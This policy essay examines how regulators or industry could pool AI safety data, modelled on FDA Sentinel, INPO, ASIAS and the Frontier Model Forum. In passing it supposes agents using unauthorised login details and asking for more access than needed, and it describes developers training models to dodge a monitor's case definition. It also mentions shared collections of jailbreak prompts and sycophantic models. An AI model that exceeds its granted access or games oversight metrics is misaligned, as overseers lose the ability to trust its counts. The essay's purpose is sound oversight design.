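The public can request UK AISI's records under Britain's freedom of information law, which has exemptions for information that a company gave in confidence and information whose release would harm commercial interests. English law can also stop someone from *using* confidential information for a purpose other than the one for which they received it. A UK AISI agreement that covers only one model might therefore restrict comparisons even without an explicit ban.

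Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

The deletion rule could greatly limit pooling, depending on what "purpose" means. If it means supervising AI models in general, the AI Office could keep a developer's documents and compare them with later ones. If it means a single investigation, the Office might have to delete them before it could use them to study the next model.

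Article 78 allows warnings and exchanges of information between authorities. The Commission can also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. It isn't obvious that UK AISI or CAISI would qualify, since neither regulates developers.

In California, developers that remove trade secrets or security-sensitive details from their published safety documents must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and risk summaries sent to the state's emergency services office are exempt from public records requests.

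From 2027, however, the office must produce an annual report that combines and anonymises what it has learned about serious incidents. Individual reports stay confidential, but the law covers so few developers that they may be able to work out each other's totals by subtraction.

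## Pooled monitoring after release

Even if the law let the FDA use every company's files freely, the agency would still miss some harms, because the files mostly describe trials, which are too small to catch the rarest harms. Far more people take a drug after approval. The FDA (2014) counted about 934,000 Americans who got the blood thinner dabigatran (Pradaxa) from a pharmacy in roughly its first three years on sale. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would produce about 93 cases among them, though someone would still have to notice what the cases had in common.

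Trials are also too short to detect harms that develop slowly. At the end of 2024, the FDA was still studying whether three psoriasis drugs it had approved years earlier cause lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

### Reports without a count of users

The FDA's older tool for finding such harms is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), a database of suspected side effects. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, and companies must pass on the reports they receive. *Hemorrhagic risk of concomitant direct oral anticoagulants and fluoroquinolones*, published in January 2026, drew on 17.4 million reports.

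From a report, the FDA learns that someone bled while taking a drug, but not how many people took it without bleeding. The number of reports it can expect is

N × λ × r,

where N is the number of users, λ is the share of users who suffer the harm, and r is the share of cases that anyone reports. Sales data can give a rough figure for N, but r is usually unknown and changes over time.

Suppose that 100,000 people take a new drug and 500,000 take an old one, and that 2% of each group bleed. If doctors report 10% of the cases on the new drug, because it is unfamiliar, and 1% of those on the old one, the FDA will get 200 reports about the new drug and 100 about the old one. Per user, the new drug will look ten times as dangerous, although patients bleed at the same rate on both.

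Something like this probably happened with dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with a common heart rhythm disorder. All blood thinners can cause bleeding, but *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) describes an unusually high rate of bleeding reports, higher than for warfarin, the older standard drug. In December 2011 the FDA announced that it was investigating (FDA, 2011). It could query insurers' records as well as use the reports.

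### How Sentinel answers a question

The 2007 act that let the FDA order new studies also required it to build a system that actively looks for risks. The agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008, began with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, and started the full system in February 2016, according to the FDA's history of the project.

Sentinel has no central database of patients. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, but convert them into a common data model, which is a shared set of tables and definitions. More than 900 automatic checks look for errors in the converted data. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes how a study then works:

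1. FDA staff choose the drugs, the outcome, the patients and the dates.
2. The Operations Center turns the question into a program and sends it to the organisations that hold the data.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own records.
4. Each sends back summary results, such as the number of new users and the number who bled, but not the patients' records.
5. The Operations Center combines the results and reports to the FDA.

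For example, one dabigatran query went out on 1 August 2012. According to the Sentinel Initiative, it returned the number of new users of each drug, the days they were at risk, and new cases of bleeding in the brain or the digestive tract. FAERS lacks these day counts.

In October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative reported that its database was receiving new data from 138.7 million people. It covered 1.5 billion person-years and 25.2 billion pharmacy dispensings.

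Drug companies don't have to supply any data. An insurer pays for every company's drugs, so regulators can compare competing products with a single query. Because the evidence comes from insurers and health systems rather than from rivals' confidential applications, most of the legal limits on using those applications don't apply.

### An alarm that was mostly wrong

The pilot covered about 10,600 new dabigatran users. According to NEJM Clinician, it found 1.6 cases of digestive bleeding per 100,000 days of treatment, and rates of both digestive and brain bleeding were lower than with warfarin. In November 2012 the FDA announced that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran (Sentinel Initiative's *Update on the Risk for Serious Bleeding Events with the Anticoagulant Pradaxa*). Southworth and colleagues called the large number of reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting",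 according to the medical journal NEJM's blog.

But the pilot's reassuring result was also partly wrong. In 2014 the FDA finished a study of more than 134,000 people on Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans. It matched new users of dabigatran and warfarin on many characteristics. The hazard ratios below compare how fast events occurred on the two drugs, and a ratio above 1 means more events on dabigatran.

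| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Stroke caused by a clot | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
| Bleeding in the brain | 0.34 (0.26–0.46) |
| Major digestive bleeding | 1.28 (1.14–1.44) |
| Heart attack | 0.92 (0.78–1.08) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |

For every 1,000 people treated for a year, dabigatran was associated with about eight more major gastrointestinal bleeds and six fewer brain bleeds. The FDA still considered the drug's benefits greater than its risks and did not change its label.

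The pilot may have missed the digestive bleeding because of confounding, which occurs when the groups being compared already differ in ways that affect the outcome. *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* shows how large this problem can be for these two drugs. Before adjustment, people who started warfarin had 78 major bleeds per 1,000 person-years, compared with 48 for people who started dabigatran. But the dabigatran group was younger, with healthier kidneys and less previous bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The FDA acknowledged that the pilot couldn't adjust rigorously for such differences. It also noted that everyone in the Medicare study was at least 65, and that dabigatran's risk of digestive bleeding increases with age.

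### Rates from several companies' drugs

Two later studies come closer to pooling across companies. In the first, FDA staff read about an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, one of an old and widely used group of heart drugs called beta-blockers. The agency used Sentinel to count how many children took any beta-blocker and measure how often their blood sugar dropped. It combined the results with FAERS reports, published cases and poison-centre data, and then approved a label warning for the whole class.

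In the second, a company wanted to sell sotagliflozin to people with type 1 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Sotagliflozin is the same type of drug as empagliflozin and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Some people with type 1 diabetes were already taking related drugs off-label, so the FDA used Sentinel to measure how often they developed ketoacidosis. The rate did not decline between 2013 and 2024. In October 2024, after seeing this and other evidence, the FDA's advisers voted 11–3 that the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA has not approved that use.

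Between 2022 and 2024, the Sentinel Operations Center counted 17 studies after which the FDA decided it didn't need to act, compared with four that contributed to label changes and one that contributed to a product withdrawal.

Sentinel can also scan thousands of diagnoses for any that are unusually common among a drug's users, without starting from a suspicion. By the 2025 assessment, the FDA had investigated two alerts from these scans as possible new signals and closed both after an initial look. So far, Sentinel has been more useful for checking suspicions than for discovering unsuspected harms.

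### Questions Sentinel can't answer

Before the FDA orders a company to study a serious risk after approval, it must decide that FAERS and Sentinel are not sufficient to assess that risk. It recorded 134 such safety concerns between 2022 and 2024. The table gives the main reasons the systems were judged insufficient, leaving out concerns about unexpected harms in pregnancy. One concern can have several reasons.

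| What was wrong with Sentinel's data | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| No laboratory results or similar clinical data | 60 |
| Billing codes can't identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| Nobody has validated a way to find the condition from codes | 25 |
| The answer is in doctors' notes | 25 |
| Patients' records don't cover a long enough period | 25 |
| The study needs another source, such as causes of death | 21 |
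| No record of medicines bought without a prescription | 9 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

Pooled insurance claims almost always cover enough patients, but insurers collect them to pay bills, and a bill for a blood test usually doesn't include the result. Even a fairly accurate method of identifying cases may not be enough. Researchers had a method for identifying progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, and about 90% of the cases it flagged were correct. The FDA still wanted a more precise method for patients with multiple sclerosis.

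The FDA has begun linking claims to hospital and clinic records, which contain more detail. But the commercial part of the linked network covers about 21 million people, far fewer than the claims database.

### What a Sentinel for AI would count

No government is publicly known to run a system like this for AI, although the reasons for having one are similar to those for drugs. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one session in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test runs without a failure. Testers also can't wait long enough to see harms that build up over time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for AI monitoring based on drug safety monitoring, lists dependence on a chatbot, the replacement of human company and the loss of skills among these harms.

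*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the available information into how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. An AI equivalent of Sentinel would have to connect data on use to data on incidents.

The right measure of exposure would depend on the harm. For dependence on a chatbot, it could be months of regular use by people of a given age. For attacks by AI agents, it could be the number of sessions in which an agent had internet access. The number of registered users would be a poor measure for either, since one customer may ask a single question a month while another runs agents all day.

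The outcome must be one that a program can find in the logs and a person can confirm. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague, but "the agent used login details that the user had not given it" could work. Rare outcomes also need checking by hand. If four sessions in a million are real cases and a classifier wrongly flags one session in 100,000, it will raise ten false alarms for every four real cases.

The common format might have one row per session, with the model version, the tools and safeguards in use, the session's length, the user's age group and any confirmed outcome. Age could matter a lot, and *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the example of a sudden increase in session length, which may be healthy in adults but a sign of dependence in teenagers.

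The text of the conversations would stay with the developers, just as medical records stay with insurers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that queries could follow: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For example, among agent sessions that had internet access, how many used unauthorised login details per quarter?

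Sentinel's insurers have little to lose if a study finds that a drug is dangerous, but an AI developer would be counting its own product's failures, and this difference is hard to remove. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours reporting run by a regulator because the company that deploys a system may itself be the problem. An agency could check a developer's count by opening ordinary accounts, staging sessions with known outcomes, and seeing whether the count includes those sessions.

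Developers also lack access to some logs. A company that builds an app on someone else's model may be the only one that knows what happened to the user. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no log that anyone could query.

### Three labs' counts, separately and together

Suppose three labs each add a memory feature that lets an agent keep notes from one session to the next. An agency asks them how many sessions ended with the agent using unauthorised login details, with the feature on and with it off. The numbers in this table are invented.

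| Lab | Sessions in each group | Cases with memory on | Cases with memory off | Chance of a split at least this uneven if memory has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 million | 10 | 4 | 18% |
| B | 2 million | 8 | 3 | 23% |
| C | 1 million | 7 | 3 | 34% |
| Combined | 7 million | 25 | 10 | 1.7% |

Each lab's safety team could reasonably attribute its own result to chance. In the pooled data, the agency sees 3.6 cases per million sessions with memory and 1.4 without, a ratio of 2.5 (95% interval about 1.2 to 5.2). That is a signal worth following up, although if the agency ran 60 queries a year, it should expect about one result this uneven by chance alone.

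Simple totals are fair here because each lab has the same number of sessions in both groups. Otherwise, the agency would have to compare sessions only within the same lab, as Mosholder did with antidepressant trials. Comparing within labs also reduces the problem of missed cases. If lab A's software finds only half of its cases, both with memory on and with memory off, the lab's ratio stays about the same. But its rate would be too low, so the agency shouldn't conclude from the table that lab A's model is safer than lab C's.

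The result could still have the same weakness as the dabigatran pilot, because people who turn memory on may give their agents longer and harder tasks, which offer more chances to misbehave. Unlike an insurer, a developer can solve this by switching the feature on for a random half of willing users. If all three labs did this for a month, the agency would have something close to a pooled clinical trial.

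### Incident reports in late 2026

Existing rules mostly cover individual incidents. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, require providers and deployers to report to national authorities, though the EU has postponed its high-risk duties until at least December 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. The Act and its code of practice also require companies to monitor their products after release but don't specify how to analyse the data, so two developers could comply and still produce numbers that nobody can compare.

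California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, are narrower. They apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither requires the state to publish the individual reports.

Reports like these can be enough to act on for the worst events. *The Watchtower Imperative* proposes that a single severe incident trigger a response, however many minor ones there were, and a government shouldn't wait for usage data before responding to an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. But incident reports alone can't show whether a more common harm is becoming more likely per use. If reported incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, assuming people report the same share of cases as before.

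The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, both public, gather incidents mainly from the news. They have the same problem as FAERS, because their counts depend on how many people use AI, how often it harms them and how often anyone reports the harm. News coverage also over-represents sudden, dramatic events described in English.

Mengesha and colleagues show how unstable such counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in the United States. They found two entries for 2024, covering one case each, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase came from three entries that each described many people, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single company's decision to publish a number can therefore greatly change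 the apparent size of the problem.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a government system that would collect reports from both developers and users. Such a system would probably find more incidents, but it would still need a count of how much AI is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) likewise argues that accurate monitoring requires better exposure data.

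In March 2026, the American center signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing confidential data, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). OpenMined's program PySyft lets researchers study a dataset without seeing it or getting a copy (Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). This method resembles the step in which Sentinel sends a program to an insurer. But the agreement is for research on evaluating AI systems, and the announcement doesn't mention routine monitoring of their use.

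*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center can also test models after release. However, such tests can't show how often a model harms the public.

Pooled monitoring mostly lacks legal authority and common standards, rather than software. No American or British agency can require several developers to answer the same question about their logs. The European Commission can demand information, but it hasn't announced a common query. Developers don't have to report exposure in a standard unit, and they have no shared definition of a case precise enough for a program to apply. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records and found breaches it hadn't known about, which suggests that such queries can be worthwhile even inside one company.

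### Privacy and security objections

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so many would object to any government query of the logs, even one that returned only counts. An agency that can count AI agents misusing passwords can use the same system to count people asking about a protest. A narrow enough query can also expose an individual. If the agency asks about one employer on one day and gets a count of 1, the employer may be able to guess who it was.

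A law could limit the purposes of queries and forbid answers based on very few people. The agency could also publish its queries. Sentinel posts the results of all its routine analyses, along with the code for those that test whether a drug causes a harm.

Each lab could also add random noise to its counts to help hide whether any single session is in the data. In the invented example, suppose the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, a common choice for this purpose. The combined difference of 15 cases would then have a standard error of about 6.9, compared with 5.9 without noise. The signal would be weaker but still visible. Noise would distort a query's result more if only two or three cases were expected, and those cases may be the most serious.

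Monitoring could also require developers to keep conversations that they would otherwise delete, which would increase the amount of data that could be stolen. A developer could instead count outcomes as they happen and keep only the totals, but then nobody could use the old conversations to answer new questions.

The queries are a security risk, since a malicious program running inside several leading labs could do great damage. Developers would want to inspect the code before running it. Inspection works for a query about passwords, but not for one about a secret attack technique, because the code could reveal what the government is looking for. Tools that let two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs might help, if they can handle billions of sessions.

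A developer that knows the exact definition of a case could train its model to avoid behavior that meets the definition without making the model safer. For example, an agent might stop using stolen passwords but start asking users for more access than it needs. The agency could keep some definitions secret until it has collected the data, but developers would then find it harder to check what they had agreed to count.

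## Safety information sharing run by industry

Developers might accept monitoring more readily if they ran it themselves. They also have more data than any government tester. In July 2026, Anthropic had more than 1,000 times as many test runs to search for breaches as UK AISI made in the challenge that went wrong that month. Companies can also act quickly. The contractor Irregular told OpenAI about another breach five days after Anthropic found its own.

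Supporters also argue that companies admit more to people who can't punish them. Suppose a firm finds a fault in its product. Reporting it costs r, including any fine. If the firm says nothing, someone finds out anyway with probability d, and the firm then loses F. A firm that cares only about money reports the fault if

r < d × F.

Suppose reporting a fault costs a firm $1 million, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of discovery and a $30 million loss if discovered. Hiding the fault costs $3 million on average, so the firm reports it. A $5 million fine for reported faults would raise the cost of reporting to $6 million, and the firm would keep quiet. It therefore makes sense to protect firms that report, but this works best if somebody else can punish those that don't.

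### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that year. A presidential commission had urged the industry to set and police its own standards, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The utilities fund INPO through dues.

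The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2026. INPO teams visit each plant about every two years. They watch its operators handle simulated emergencies, score the plant from 1 to 5 and present the results to the utility's chief executive. Utilities were expected to lend about 650 experts for short assignments in 2025, so people who run one company's reactors help inspect another's.

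INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and other events from all its members. When it sees a pattern, it sends every plant recommendations that become part of the industry's standards. It did this in 2014 after a rise in serious engineering problems. By INPO's own account, performance began to improve immediately, though some improvement might have followed an unusually bad period anyway.

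INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. If a utility ignores it, INPO goes to the chief executive, then the board, and can finally suspend the utility's membership. It also sends its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, and a plant's rating affects its premiums, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the same slides, some members resisted INPO during its first five years.

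The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. A harsh letter from INPO the next year helped force out the utility's top executives, as Joseph Rees recounts in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

Utilities had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's plants. The commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill concluded that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes American reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this made them each other's insurers and led them to create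 INPO.

American nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO. NEI, the industry's own trade association, credits several causes, including a strong regulator, in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

The arrangement has also kept information from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC didn't issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it dropped about 6% of the notices it would otherwise have published. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's aren't public, although much of the information about the events was available elsewhere. In 1982 the NRC also cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

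### Airlines share flight records

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) is closer to Sentinel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry started it in 2007. FAA (2020) explains how it works. Airlines provide recordings from their aircraft's instruments and safety reports from their staff. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA, holds the data and removes details that would identify a flight or airline. Its systems can then combine a flight's instrument readings with radar tracks, weather and the pilot's account of what happened.

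The rules forbid using the data for punishment. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides which studies to run. Each airline can compare its own record with an anonymous industry average, and safety teams can check whether a fix has worked. By 2020, airlines had contributed 31 million flight records, up from fewer than a million in 2007.

Pooling is especially useful here because many operators have too few flights to understand their own risks, as the business aviation association NBAA points out. Airlines also fly the same models of aircraft to the same airports, so a problem at one is likely to matter to others. In the earlier formula for predicting a new product's risk, t would be small.

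The staff reports rely on a similar promise. Airline employees can report their own violations to their employer and the FAA without fear of reprisal, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. Government auditors wanted the FAA to clarify which incidents the promise doesn't cover, so that staff wouldn't mistake it for an amnesty.

ASIAS has improved what safety teams can see, but its effect on accidents is uncertain. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. ASIAS can't explain much of that fall because it began only in 2007. A United Airlines safety executive quoted by FAA pointed to a more specific achievement, the joint government-industry safety team's first approval of measures against a systemic risk that hadn't already caused a fatal accident.

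Confidentiality makes oversight harder here too. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that ASIAS covered 99% of airline operations, but that FAA safety inspectors couldn't see its national trends (DOT OIG, 2021). Inspectors overseeing a particular airline therefore lacked information that could have helped them decide what to look for.

Collecting data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Using the FAA's own records, investigators counted 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025 when airplanes and helicopters on two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 when they came within 500 feet (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The FAA had neither analysed the danger sufficiently nor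 acted in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

The accident is stronger evidence against the FAA than against industry sharing. But FedScoop reports that investigators also blamed poor information sharing between the FAA and the Defense Department. In 2020, ASIAS was still trying to bring in military and helicopter operators.

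### What rival drug companies are willing to share

Drug companies compete more directly than nuclear utilities, so they have been more selective about what they share. In 2006 the Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit that grew out of the FDA's 2004 report on slow drug development, set up the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. Its members test each other's laboratory methods for detecting organ damage, with advice from regulators.

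The usual blood tests for kidney damage may not show a problem until the kidneys have lost much of their function. The consortium's members compared the results of new urine tests with visible kidney damage in rats, mostly using chemicals already known to harm kidneys. In 2008 American and European regulators accepted seven of these tests for use in rat studies. In 2018 the FDA accepted a set of six for early trials in people. Companies had a reason to do this work because regulators would accept results from these tests in the companies' own applications.

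Ten large drug companies founded TransCelerate, another nonprofit, in 2012. Its projects include pooling records from control groups, the patients in finished trials who took a placebo or a standard treatment. Related work lets companies compare toxicology results from control animals.

Suppose three of 100 patients on a new drug suffer liver damage, and none of 100 on placebo do. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. But if pooled records from earlier trials show that only 0.2% of similar patients normally suffer such damage, chance alone would produce three or more cases among 100 only about one time in 900. The comparison can still mislead if patients in the earlier trials were healthier or doctors tested their livers less often.

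In both projects, the companies mainly share test methods, known poisons and control groups. Neither project requires a company to show rivals bad results for its own experimental drug. That makes cooperation easier, but this kind of sharing wouldn't have revealed the suicide-related risk of antidepressants, because detecting it depended on comparing each company's drug with a placebo.

### What AI developers have shared

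The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI developers founded in 2023, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, lists them). All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about frontier AI risks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers several kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

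- weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get past their safeguards
- attempts to break into or manipulate models
- dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all of these kinds of information, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The exchange had also helped the Forum develop test data and guidance on biology and cyber questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member developers.

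The update doesn't say how many reports each member made, how serious they were or what anyone changed as a result. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

*Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, an online article that cites Bloomberg, claims that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing methods for detecting Chinese companies that train their own models on American models' answers. If true, this shows that fierce competitors can pool sensitive information. But such copying costs all three companies money, so their cooperation against it is little evidence of whether they would tell each other about faults in their own products.

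The breaches of 2026 were a harder test for the Forum. OpenAI, Google and Meta were all members, but each learned from Irregular, a supplier they shared, about its cases in Irregular's tests. The Forum may have helped privately afterwards, but in this instance Irregular was a better source of warnings than the companies' agreement with each other.

The June 2026 executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to the Federal Register. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws in software, checks the flaws and helps distribute fixes. If two labs' models find the same hole in hospital software, it can prevent duplicated work and get the hospital a fix sooner. Its duties under the order don't include pooling information about faults in the models themselves.

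### Competitors and private evaluators as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models with some safeguards relaxed. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models, and both published their results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. It also found that every model except o3 was, to some degree, too quick to agree with users. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

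Neither company could have learned as much by testing only its own models. A competitor also has a motive to look hard for faults and the expertise to find them. But each company knew its own models better and may have set up the tests in a way that suited those models. The exercise covered only two companies, and either could have refused to take part.

A private evaluator can compare more developers' models without selling a rival one, as METR does with its time horizons. It may also find the same weakness at two companies, though a confidentiality agreement could stop it from telling them.

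Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. That doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings, but readers comparing such reports need to know whether every company had the same right of approval.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could see records that ordinary testers don't. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that checking only an AI agent's final result can miss a serious mistake made along the way. An evaluator with access to complete records at both companies could look for the same mistake in each.

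How useful embedding evaluators is for pooling depends on their contracts. If each company hires different evaluators and forbids them to compare notes, they will learn more about each company, but their findings won't be combined. As noted earlier, developers can also restrict evaluators' access or stop using them. A fixed term would help, as would a right for evaluators to publish that their access had ended.

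The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has a similar gap, because each company can choose its own outside auditor. The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) also agreed to strengthen their internal controls and appoint a board committee. President Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

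### Weaknesses and possible remedies

Members may hold back their worst results. In the example of the nine drug firms, the pooled trials had 54 cases on the drugs and 27 on placebo. If three firms, each with nine cases on its drug and two on placebo, withheld their results, the remaining total would be 27 against 21. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost half the time. A scheme that covered six of the nine firms could therefore miss the signal.

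Supporters can reply that regulators also depend on what companies send them, as Study 329 showed. But the FDA can demand the missing forms. An industry scheme could ask members to let an outsider check a random sample of their records, much as INPO visits plants instead of relying only on their reports.

Free-riding is another danger. Writing up a newly discovered attack takes a developer staff time, and the other five members can then use the report to fix their models without doing that work. All six may be better off if everyone shares, but each would save money by reading the others' reports and writing none. A scheme can limit full access to members that contribute. That rule would be hard to enforce fairly, because a developer that submits few reports may have a safe model or a weak testing team, or may be withholding what it found.

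Competition law limits how much companies can cooperate on safety. American antitrust law lets competitors share safety information, but they risk breaking the law if the exchange helps them coordinate prices or product plans. Telling a rival about an attack prompt is unlikely to cause legal trouble. But if all the developers agreed to delay their next models until they had fixed the weakness behind the attack, customers or antitrust officials might challenge the delay as an agreement to compete less.

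Meserole, the Forum's director, asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. The 2010 oil spill commission had noted that an oil-industry equivalent of INPO might need an antitrust exemption, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. Export controls have limited even an established scheme like INPO, which has had to reduce what it shares with its international counterpart, according to the NRC.

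An exemption for narrowly defined safety information seems reasonable. Exempting agreements about release dates would be riskier, because companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. If a delay is necessary, a government can order it for everyone without asking competitors to agree.

Secrecy leaves customers, researchers and smaller developers uninformed. Some of it is necessary, for example to keep working attack prompts private. Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that companies need clearer protections before they will share more, and says that companies can brief governments voluntarily. But the Forum could publish the number of reports by type, how long members took to fix the problems and how many members were affected, without describing any attack. With only six members, it would have to keep the categories broad enough to hide each company's share.

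### Industry and regulators compared

The table compares the five conditions for pooling. The middle column describes INPO and ASIAS, and the last one mainly the Frontier Model Forum.

| Condition | Regulator with legal powers | Established industry schemes | AI industry in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can require data from every firm | INPO monitors plants across the industry; ASIAS covers 99% of airline operations | Six Forum members; xAI and the Chinese developers are outside |
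| Comparable data | Can require a common format | INPO uses one rating scale; MITRE processes airlines' records | Sharing rules exist, but no common measure is public |
| Similar products | Varies widely | High for airlines that fly the same aircraft | Uncertain, since rates of misbehaviour differ greatly between models |
| Permission to use data | Set by law, with limits on helping competitors | Members consent in return for confidentiality | Members consent, with doubts about antitrust and export controls |
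| Power to act | Can order tests, warnings or withdrawal | Peer pressure, insurance and, for INPO, suspension of membership | No publicly known penalties in the Forum's agreement |

The clearest advantage of industry-run sharing is permission, because companies can agree to share information that no current law requires them to disclose. The AI schemes are weakest on coverage and power, which are harder to fix by agreement.

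A mixed arrangement could keep much of the advantage. A neutral body would hold the developers' reports, remove names from what it sent to competitors and keep routine reports from being used for punishment. MITRE has held airlines' confidential data since ASIAS began, and the Federation of American Scientists has already named a MITRE centre as a possible assessor of the government's cyber benchmark. Government testers should still get the combined trends, unlike the FAA inspectors who couldn't see them.

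The law would also have to set penalties high enough to deter firms from hiding incidents. If officials discovered one hidden incident in ten, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would average only $100,000 per hidden incident.
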